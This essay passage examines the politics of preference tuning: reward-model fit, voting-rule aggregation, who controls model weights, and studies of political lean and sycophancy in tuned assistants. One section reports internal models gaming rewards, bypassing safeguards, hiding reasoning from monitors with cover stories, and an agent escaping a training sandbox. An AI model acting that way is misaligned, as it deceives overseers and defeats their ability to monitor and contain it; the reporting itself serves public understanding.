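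The assumption of an exact fit is false. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) audited an open-source reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset. Training raised the share of pairs on which the model scored the human's choice higher from 57% to 74%. On the other 26%, the trained model scored the rejected answer higher. On 8% of all pairs, the model had scored the human's choice higher before training but scored the rejected answer higher afterwards.

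They also had GPT-4 Turbo tag every text for 19 features to estimate how each one affected the score. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before training and raised it by 2.09 afterwards. Eloquence, which they class as an unintended influence, still added 0.81 after training. Poor labels may explain some of the mismatch between the model's choices and the human ones. On the pairs where the two differed both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human one only 34% of the time.

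The assistant's priorities can also differ from the reward model's. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models came close to the human annotators' priorities, but that RLHF did little to pass these on to the two small language models in the study. They measured this by asking the models to choose between two answers, which may not reflect how the models write their own. Still, the finding is a reason to treat the table as an account of what the method is meant to do.

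### What a third answer does

With three possible answers, the pooling formula can score one answer above another that most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters rank A above B above C, and the other 40% rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But if raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit scores B about 0.31 above A. At β = 0.1 and with equal priors, the assistant gives B about 95% of the time, even though 60% of raters still prefer A to B.

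Siththaranjan and colleagues explained why in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They proved that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, Bradley-Terry learning combines their judgements by a voting rule called the Borda count. As defined in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), an answer's Borda count is the sum of the shares of raters who prefer it to each alternative. A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and B gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.

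This may be a good result. B is nobody's last choice, whereas A is the last choice of 40% of the raters, and the Borda count favours answers that most people can accept. Many people would want that from an assistant that serves everyone, while others would say that the majority should get its way. Democratic theorists have long argued about this, and a developer who adopts the standard formula takes a side in that dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

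The Borda count's result also depends on which answers are compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, warns that adding near-copies of an answer can change the winner. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Procaccia and colleagues showed that engineers can protect the result against such copies by reweighting the Bradley-Terry objective.

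Other results concern simpler reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that such a model can go against a majority even when raters compare every pair equally often. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) shows that the best-fitting reward can rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers it. The Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimous preferences when the reward is not restricted to fixed features. Large reward models learn their own features, so it is unclear how often they violate unanimous preferences in practice.

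Mishra draws a more sweeping conclusion from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose we want a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and that:

- ranks X above Y if everyone does;
- ranks X against Y using only people's views of X and Y;
- never produces a cycle; and
- does not let one person decide everything.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions for every possible set of rankings. Mishra infers that no voting rule is uniquely right for RLHF, so two developers with identical raters could build differently aligned assistants. He wants developers to publish their voting rules. The inference is sound and the request sensible. But Arrow's theorem alone doesn't establish his further claim that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. The theorem also applies to national elections, which countries still hold. It shows that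 a developer must give up one of the conditions, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives up the second, as the example with C shows.

Mishra bases the further claim on Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule respecting unanimous preferences cannot also guarantee even two people the final say over some private matter of their own, such as the colour of their walls. His political party example does not produce the contradiction, because one of the two raters' rankings satisfies every demand in it. The theorem is correct, but it concerns a single choice made for everyone, whereas an assistant can answer two users differently. Mishra's own recommendation, to build assistants for particular groups, would also allow answers to differ.

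### How binding the result is

An assistant that nearly always gives answer A on abortion settles what its users hear when they ask about it, unless they push for something else, but it does not settle the law on abortion. People argue about what a widely used assistant should say, so this is a real issue in Winner's sense, though a narrower one than the question the user asked.

Joerges's objection that the height of the bridges made little difference applies here as well. If a developer has already fixed the answer with a filter or a written rule, changing β or the pool of raters may not change the model's answer. Tuning choices have the most influence on questions that no explicit rule covers, and on those questions critics will find it hardest to identify who decided the answer.

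Winner compared technical choices to "legislative acts" because equipment, investment and habit fix them for generations. Assistants do not last that long, but preference data may. Anthropic's researchers collected their early preference comparisons to evaluate training techniques, not to define "helpful" or "harmless". Revel and colleagues report that the resulting dataset had about 330,000 downloads in one month of 2024 and about 108,000 in the next. Judgements that crowdworkers made for one company's experiment may therefore have shaped models that neither they nor the company saw.

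## Do alignment techniques need centralised authority?

An engineer can change β or hire different raters and still end up with a working assistant. Winner thought some technologies leave much less room for choice. He called them "inherently political" because a society that adopts one also takes on a particular arrangement of power, however the technology is designed. Growers could argue about adding sorters to the tomato harvester, but with an inherently political technology the important decision is whether to adopt it at all. If alignment techniques were like this, every aligned assistant would come with a central authority over it, and arguments about raters and voting rules would miss that larger issue.

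### Cotton mills, bombs and solar panels

Winner takes one of his main examples from "On Authority", a short essay Friedrich Engels wrote in 1872 against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. Engels argues that even if a revolution gave workers ownership of the factories, those in a cotton mill would still have to keep regular hours and obey whoever coordinates the work, because the steam engine sets the pace and production stops if people do as they please. He says the same of railways and ships at sea. Marx, by contrast, expected mechanisation to make the hierarchical division of labour obsolete in the first volume of *Capital*.

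The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case. Because it is so lethal, any state, democratic or dictatorial, has to keep it under a rigid chain of command, closed to anything that might make it unpredictable. The link to politics is looser for solar power. Its advocates say it suits a democratic society because small communities can build and understand their own equipment, but they do not claim that a solar panel requires democracy.

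Winner separates two questions about how a technology relates to an arrangement of power. The first is whether the technology requires the arrangement, as a practical necessity in the way that a car needs wheels, or is only "strongly compatible" with it. The second is whether the arrangement holds among the people who run the system or in the society around it.

| | Among the people who run the system | In the society around it |
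|---|---|---|
| Strictly required | The bomb needs a rigid chain of command | Safe reliance on nuclear power may be possible only in a totalitarian state (a claim by the environmentalist Denis Hayes) |
| Strongly compatible | Many large technical systems run well under central managers | Solar power suits self-governing communities |

A system's internal need for authority can spread to the society around it. Winner's example is a proposal to fuel reactors with plutonium, which thieves or terrorists could steal. Guarding it might mean subjecting ordinary citizens, as well as workers in the industry, to background checks, wiretaps and informers. Russell Ayres, who studied the legal consequences, expected that once someone had stolen some plutonium, the case for turning the country upside down to recover it would be overwhelming.

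One counterexample refutes a claim that a technology requires central authority, but a claim that it is compatible with central authority describes a tendency and can survive several. Winner adds that evidence alone cannot settle what is "required", because we also have to weigh practical convenience against other moral claims, such as workers' right to a say in running their factory.

### Who can train and align a model

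Looking only at the algorithm can miss the politics of an alignment technique. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, criticise philosophers of technology for concentrating on single artifacts and their immediate effects. On its own, a preference-tuning algorithm requires very little authority. It needs a base model, some judgements and enough computing power, and academic researchers routinely apply it to small models with public data. Someone has to choose the judgements, but that could be a university, a cooperative or a single hobbyist.

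The model itself is usually the expensive part. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, borrows George Orwell's idea that tanks favour despotism because they are complex and costly to make, while muskets and rifles are democratic. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it looked to Stanley like a tank. By August 2025 he was less sure, because more organisations could build models and people could do useful work with compressed models on their own computers. He suggests watching whether training remains "big science" on the scale of the Manhattan Project, whether people can run the models they want on local hardware, and whether open models continue to do well.

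Stanley also argues that design and law can offset a technology's political leaning. Broadcast television lends itself to despotic government, but independent control and free speech rights can counteract this. Photocopiers helped Soviet dissidents, but a copier that marks each page so the authorities can trace it is much less useful to a dissident. He therefore claims that language models are compatible with a particular kind of politics, not that they require it, and he expects policy to affect the outcome.

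The Swiss model Apertus is a good test of the stronger claim. Researchers at two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre developed it in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025). According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website, the team has documented the training data, code, weights, methods and alignment principles so that others can reproduce them. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads in the first year and some real-world uses.

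Training and aligning a usable model therefore requires neither a private company nor secrecy, which refutes the strict claim as far as firms are concerned. But Apertus was trained on a national supercomputer, which few institutions have, and Ibrahim adds that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. The claim of compatibility survives, because the strongest models still come from organisations that can raise enormous sums.

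*AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, a flyingpenguin blog post replying to the writer Jürgen Geuter, argues that the leading firms concentrate power because of how they are financed and owned, and that a model does not need its laboratory in the way that the bomb needs the state. The post also describes the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that the US Army gave to three-man crews in 1961. The army had decentralised the firing, but every warhead still came from the state's weapons plants. The same is partly true of large models, since few places can produce them. The important difference is that people can copy a published model as often as they like, while every new warhead needs more enriched material.

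Public ownership does not remove every political objection. Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, argues that a "public" or "open source" model is no solution if its makers take people's data without consent, as companies have done. The Apertus team partly meets this objection by respecting opt-outs and removing personal information. But Williams wants people to agree before anyone uses their data, and an opt-out leaves it to people to object.

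In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) think that Winner's account of inherently political artifacts deserves more attention. They argue that when governments adopt AI, its need for data, expertise and infrastructure requires a new, horizontal structure of governance, and also attracts partnerships between public bodies and companies. The first claim is strict and the second is weaker, but they do not claim that AI needs a single commander. They worry that a government can lose power to its suppliers without anyone deciding that it should, and they want officials to recognise the pull of these arrangements so that they can resist it.

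### Keeping hold of the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over its later behaviour. Anyone with a copy can train it further on different judgements and remove refusals that the developer trained into it.

Whether this counts as a failure of alignment depends on the target. If an assistant should do what its user intends, giving the user the weights is no loss and may even help. If it should also follow principles that bind the user, such as refusing to help build a weapon, someone other than the user has to control it. Gabriel's preferred target, fair principles for people who disagree, is the second kind. The technique is the same in both cases, so the need for central control comes from the chosen target combined with how dangerous the model's abilities are. Winner observes that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, while a ship parked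 at the dock needs only a caretaker. Similarly, a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon needs little guarding.

### Monitoring and updating

Developers also have to find out how an assistant behaves after release and correct it. Openness makes this harder. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, reports that the Apertus researchers gained direct feedback from real-world use for the first time when the Swiss company Proton put version 1.5 into its assistant, Lumo. Apertus had been public for about a year by then. The researchers got this feedback through a partnership, without taking control of everyone's copies. To update a model, a developer needs information from some of its users, which a company, a public service or volunteers could supply. The Apertus team's choice of a company fits Keymolen and van der Haak's expectation about partnerships.

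Monitoring for misuse is harder to decentralise. Whoever runs a model can inspect what it does, but users who run their own downloaded copies won't report themselves if they intend harm. The danger is therefore again the reason for wanting a central monitor, but companies also have commercial reasons to want the same access. Stanley expects a few dominant providers to collect people's queries, uploaded documents and conversations with a chatbot therapist, partly because this could bring in a lot of advertising revenue. An outsider who knows only that a company reads its users' conversations cannot tell whether it does so for safety or for profit. As with plutonium, a safety measure inside the system could become surveillance of the public.

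### Models that stay inside the firm

The question of withholding models became urgent in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Employees were debating whether to reserve the most capable future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new models. One idea was to keep the most capable systems inside the top companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics.

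The employees' reasons mostly concern danger. Models that learn by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Monitors have relied on models writing out their reasoning, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide it or produce a cover story. Employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety and release too much, but a firm could also make a lot of money by keeping its best model and selling only the results.

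If companies withhold their best models, Stanley's hope for a musket becomes less plausible, because the models that people can run themselves would fall further behind. But the danger does not show that companies should be in control. States run the chain of command around the bomb, and the same argument would support control by a public laboratory or an international body.

Keeping a model inside a firm also doesn't guarantee control over it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits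 on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different kind of authority, covering all the laboratories. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

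Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories comply or what would happen to one that did not. Without a checker, cautious laboratories would have little protection against rivals, and that protection was a main reason for having shared rules. Such an agreement needs inspection but not necessarily a single authority, since rival states have limited their weapons by treaty without a common government. In the post containing the proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had set out a role for governments and called for national and international standards, with the United States in the lead.

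### Safety as a reason, and as an excuse

Some hierarchy may be justified. In a statement on the future of AI, OpenAI argues that the balance of power is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people. It says the balance is also wrong if individuals lack broad access to AI and control over it, or if one company or oligopoly controls the economy. Winner could accept much of this, since he thinks the atomic bomb leaves no alternative to strict control.

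He warns that once people accept an argument from necessity, they discount other reasons. When someone says that workers or citizens should have a say, the answer is "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad". In his view, societies that rely on large technical systems come to treat justice and liberty as idealistic next to whatever keeps the system running. He cites a study of American business leaders who judged government by the kind of authority that worked in their firms.

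Williams makes a similar point about claims that AI is inevitable. If AI has to come, the argument goes, then "we" had better build it before our competitors do, and whoever builds it sets the terms for everyone else. Williams gives an example of a false necessity claim. AI companies said it was infeasible to mark machine-written text so that others could identify it, until the press revealed that OpenAI had a system that was 99.9% accurate on text without heavy editing.

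Williams also suspects that hype lets companies present their systems as extremely powerful and beyond their responsibility. It is difficult to dismiss the power as hype now that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The point about responsibility still has force. A company that chose to train a dangerous model cannot treat the danger as something it had no part in creating, and the danger does not entitle it to decide alone who may use the model.

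Collective decisions take time, but people who warn about the dangers of AI tend to call for quick action. OpenAI has described a "closing window" for policymakers to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. That may well be true, but urgency favours whoever can already act, at present mostly AI companies. In an older statement on governing superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman and Brockman still leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

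## Do preference-tuned models lean politically, and why?

People ask AI assistants about abortion, taxes and immigration. If the design choices in preference tuning settle disputes of this kind, tuned assistants should express different views from their base models, and changing the tuning should change those views. A defender of the neutrality thesis would expect an assistant's politics to come only from what its users ask it to do. Many researchers have measured the political opinions in models' answers, so we can check which expectation is closer to the truth.

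Most of these studies report that the models lean left. But any lean is relative to a reference, such as a country's population, its parliament or the midpoint of a scale, and a model can be to the left of one and to the right of another.

### Four instruments

Some researchers give models the same opinion surveys that pollsters give people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans and compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. Their score depends on how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the people's. For example, if a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone chooses "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away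 out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

This method has a clear reference population, though here it covers only the United States. Santurkar and colleagues warn that perfectly matching a population's views is not necessarily desirable, since those would include its racist views.

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that its makers have documented little about how they developed or tested it. Some of its statements are loaded, and one is about astrology. Its scoring rules are secret, so researchers who want to score models themselves have to decide which answers count as left or right.

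In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) had several open models answer "yes", "neutral" or "no" to the 38 statements of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice tool that compares a person's answers with the positions of political parties. They then placed each model on a left-right scale based on its agreement with the parties in the Bundestag, the German parliament. On average, the models were 13.5% of the way from the midpoint to the left end when they answered in German, and 15.0% in English.

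The line follows the parliament's seating order, which puts the Left party at one end, the far-right AfD at the other and the Greens in the middle. A model that agreed only with the Greens would score as exactly central. The parliament elected in 2025 was to the right of the midpoint, so the models were further from the voters than from the centre of the scale.

A fourth method is to ask users. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Raters saw the strongest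 slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's, which they judged close to neutral on average.

Users' ratings of slant can reflect what an answer leaves out. An Alibaba model argued that the United States should abolish the death penalty, without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime. A multiple-choice test would have recorded only the conclusion. But perceived slant is a poor guide on questions of fact because, as Hall acknowledges, an answer that users think is neutral may be wrong.

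### Before and after tuning

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models answered most like moderate, lower-income Americans, while OpenAI's tuned models answered most like liberal, wealthy and well-educated ones. The table gives the similarity scores for two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the later tuned model text-davinci-003.

| Americans who call themselves | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
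|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model resembles every group less than the base model does, including liberals. It moved left only in the sense that it lost the least similarity to liberals. On most questions it gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer, and no large group of people is that united. For example, it chose the answer approving of President Biden more than 99% of the time, which Santurkar and colleagues call almost a caricature of liberal opinion. A low β similarly concentrated probability on the majority's answer in the example of raters who split 60 to 40.

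The pattern had exceptions. AI21's tuned model behaved much like its base models, and OpenAI's gave conservative answers on religion. The companies also published incomplete descriptions of the models, so some of the differences may not come from tuning.

Faulborn and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using base and tuned versions from three families of open models, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of attitudes in many countries. They used three versions of each statement: the original, a rewording and one that expressed the opposite view. They presented each version in ten ways, three times each, to 11 models, which gave 88,110 answers. Nine of the ten ways of asking let the model answer freely, and a trained classifier then judged whether each answer agreed with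 the statement.

A model's net agreement with a set of statements is the share of its answers that agree minus the share that disagree. Its score is its net agreement with right-wing statements minus its net agreement with left-wing ones, divided by two. The score runs from −1 for the left to 1 for the right, and a model that agrees with everything gets 0. The base models scored around zero, and the tuned versions scored further left in all three families. No model was clearly on the right. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and even the most skewed models were only about halfway towards the left-libertarian corner.

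GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. Its apparent leaning also depended on the question. It agreed with the right-wing position that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, but also with the left-wing position that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. A researcher who asked only one of these questions would have misjudged its views.

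A base model can average zero without being moderate. Faulborn and colleagues found that one Llama base model came out moderately to the left when asked to "give your opinion" and far to the right when asked to "please respond". *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found the same instability in free text from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a claim that it would be a disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". It seems to continue in whichever partisan voice fits the opening.

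The tuned version answered every political prompt among Tam's 84 by describing the policy or listing arguments for and against it. Tam therefore suspects that the left lean in other studies may be an artifact of forced choice, since a test that allows only "agree" or "disagree" rules out a balanced answer. Forced choice probably explains only part of the lean, because Faulborn and colleagues found a lean mostly in free text, and American users saw one in complete answers to open questions. Tam also examined only one small model.

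Tam found that tuning left the model's internal representation of partisanship in place but cut the link between that representation and the text the model produces. If the balance exists only in the output, a cue about the user's politics might be enough to upset it.

### Who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this with 30,990 answers from six leading models. They varied only how the person asking introduced themselves. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties, they counted how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

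| How the asker is described | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Introducing the asker as a university researcher made almost no difference. This fits the models' guesses about an anonymous asker, whom they took to be a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer this person wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models picked the one that Democrats favour. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

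The prompt's wording may exaggerate the effect. It began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could read as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. The models also had more room to move right than left because they started on the left. Still, a shift from about three in four questions to fewer than half is too large to dismiss, and it means a single score cannot describe how an assistant treats its users.

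The models still leaned left when nobody gave a cue, so this does not support the neutrality thesis. The result fits well with Klenk's view that what an artifact offers depends on both the artifact and its user. Tollon's pension example is also relevant, because many users never mention their politics and so get the default.

The language of the test also affects the measured lean. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, placed eight models on the economic left and the libertarian side of the Political Compass Test in English, but asking one of Google's models in French moved it sharply to the right. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied the test's language, instructions, answer format and other conditions in 300 combinations, using eight open models and 14 languages. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but how far depended heavily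 on the conditions. Results from one prompt in one language are therefore weak evidence of the size of a lean and somewhat better evidence of its direction.

### Questionnaires and real votes

People who endorse a principle may vote against a law that applies it, so a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to how a model would judge a specific proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this with Swiss politics. On the voting-advice questionnaire Smartvote, 66 models clustered on the centre-left when compared with the 184 members of parliament who had completed it. Barmettler then gave the leading models the government's booklets for 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Most of them agreed most often with parties of the centre and centre-right. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist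 party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

Two models rejected most of the proposed changes, and they rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, and a model from the French company Mistral voted no on 40.

The referendums in Barmettler's study took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so some models may have learned the results in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of the electorate on 97.9% of the proposals and on 92.3% of the close ones, which looks more like memory than political judgement. Since centrist parties are often on the winning side, a model that had memorized the results would also look centrist. The study shows convincingly that the measured lean depends on the task, but referendums held after a model's training would better measure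 its position on concrete policies.

Researchers also disagree about which models lean most. Exler and colleagues found that larger models were further left, but Faulborn and colleagues saw little effect of size among tuned open models. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, report that closed models are markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models with public weights, whereas Barmettler found no difference on Smartvote. The evidence for a general lean after tuning is much stronger than for any ranking of models.

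### Web text, raters and truth

Exler and colleagues suspect that the lean comes from the training data. If they mean the web text used in pretraining, the base models are evidence against this, because they show no consistent lean. However, these comparisons don't rule out the possibility that pretraining supplies associations that tuning then brings out, such as one between polite, careful prose and the opinions of the people who tend to write it.

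Raters are a more obvious possible cause. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups resembling the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. Hardly any of the contractors were 65 or older, and all nine models represented that age group poorly. But OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models, so the match is only suggestive. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the judgements of raters with different politics and compare the results.

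Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models instead of finished assistants. They used an OpenAI model to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data scored the left-leaning statements higher, so at least part of the lean can enter before the assistant itself is trained.

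Fulay and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of raters' opinions. They trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, such as basic facts and school science, after taking out explicitly political examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements. A model that only counted short word sequences did not reproduce the pattern on three of the datasets, which suggests that superficial features of the wording did not cause it there.

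The results by topic do not support the explanation that models lean left because the left is more often right about the facts. In the models trained on truthfulness, the lean was strongest on labour unions, where people disagree largely about values. On climate change, where there is a scientific consensus, the lean was not significantly different from that on the baseline topic. On taxation and the death penalty, the reward models favoured the right-leaning statements. An OpenAI model wrote all the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive. Fulay and colleagues say that the source of the lean still needs research.

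### From reward to assistant

A lean in the reward model matters only if it reaches the assistant, and Buyl and colleagues had found that RLHF passed on little of their reward models' priorities. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) tested this transfer by deliberately adding a gender bias, not a political one, to the preference data. A model had to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. When a label preferred the answer that went against the stereotype, the team reversed it with some probability, which they raised from one run to the next.

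They fitted ordinary reward models to these labels, then fine-tuned an assistant on the answers each model scored highest. The more labels they had reversed, the more often the assistant recommended stereotypical jobs. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. In the same experiment, a reward based on a fixed list of written criteria passed on much less of the bias. One criterion could penalise treating comparable people differently, but none could directly reward agreement with a stereotype.

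Political bias may well spread in the same way, although this experiment does not show it. Gaebler and colleagues showed that changing the reward can move a model's politics. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, each with an adjustable weight. When training assistants from three open models, they raised the weight on arguing for conservative positions and lowered the weight on arguing for liberal ones. They then asked the assistants questions on 25 American political topics, and an OpenAI model judged whether liberals or conservatives would like each answer more.

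All three assistants moved to the right as the weight rose, even on topics absent from the training. By raising or lowering it, the team made two of them at least as conservative or as liberal as the most extreme existing models. The prompts, candidate answers and training procedure stayed the same, so the experiment passes the test that Moses's bridges probably fail. It is a better argument against the neutrality thesis than any questionnaire, because changing part of the design changed the politics of the output.

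The team fine-tuned the assistant on the best of a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning is a stronger optimiser that would let the assistant search for new ways to earn the reward, so the assistant might respond to the same weights in unexpected ways.

### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a lean is a result of successful alignment. Developers commonly aim for assistants that are helpful, honest and harmless, and the argument concerns the last two aims:

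- In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These rules express a concern with harm and fairness that is central to liberal morality. Developers' guidelines do not mention authority, loyalty or sanctity, to which conservatives give more weight.
- Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, which the far right rejects more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.

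Hagendorff concludes that any model that achieves both aims must lean left, and that researchers who call this a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. To support this, Hagendorff cites studies in which liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and others that associate left-wing governments with less inequality and better public health.

The argument about honesty relies partly on Fulay and colleagues, whose results by topic do not fit it. Many of the questions on which people see a slant also have no factual answer. The American users rated answers about the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, and people who accept the same facts can still disagree about these. An honest model has to report what is known about whether the death penalty deters crime, but it can do so without supporting abolition.

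The argument about harmlessness assumes that we already know what counts as harm. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child thinks it does grave harm, while someone who doesn't believe this may think that banning it does. Telling a model to avoid harm does not settle which of them is right. If harmlessness leads to a left lean, it is because someone has decided whose view of harm to use. Hagendorff's remark about authority and loyalty supports this, because developers who left these values out could have included them. This is good evidence that alignment guidelines carry values, but it counts against the claim that a left lean is inevitable.

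Gaebler and colleagues also found that they could change a model's political lean with little effect on how much it helped with harmful requests. When they increased the reward for helpfulness, the models became more helpful and more harmful, and some moved left. If harmlessness were the main cause of the lean, a more harmful model should have moved right.

Hagendorff could reply that this is too narrow a measure of harm, because a model that argues against equality does harm even if it never explains how to build a weapon. But if conservative arguments count as harmful in themselves, a harmless model leans left by definition, and anyone who disputes the definition has no reason to accept the conclusion. Similarly, someone who thinks left-wing governments produce better outcomes can defend a left-leaning assistant on those grounds, but that is a political argument. Studies of voters and governments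 can't show that a technical procedure must produce a left-leaning model.

There are also apparent counterexamples. OpenAI and Google both train their models to avoid harm, yet GPT-4 was close to the centre in the study by Faulborn and colleagues, and users rated Google's models as nearly neutral. Hagendorff considers neutrality undesirable because it implies relativism or indifference to harm. This worry is reasonable for questions with a right answer. In Hall's example, Google's Gemini declined in 2024 to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, but a balanced answer about school vouchers is not evasive in the same way.

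### Orders and audits

The US government has treated the lean as a fault to correct. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its opening warns of ideological biases or social agendas "built into AI models", which assumes that a technology can carry values. The order leaves models sold on the private market largely alone, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Federal agencies, however, may buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI, so its idea of neutrality takes a side in a political dispute.

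According to a summary in ETO's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs, though national security systems may be exempt. The word "intentionally" brings the order close to Kroes and van de Poel's account, in which an artifact embodies only the values its makers designed it for. Most of the evidence, however, points to a lean that developers did not intend, which that part of the order, read literally, would not prohibit.

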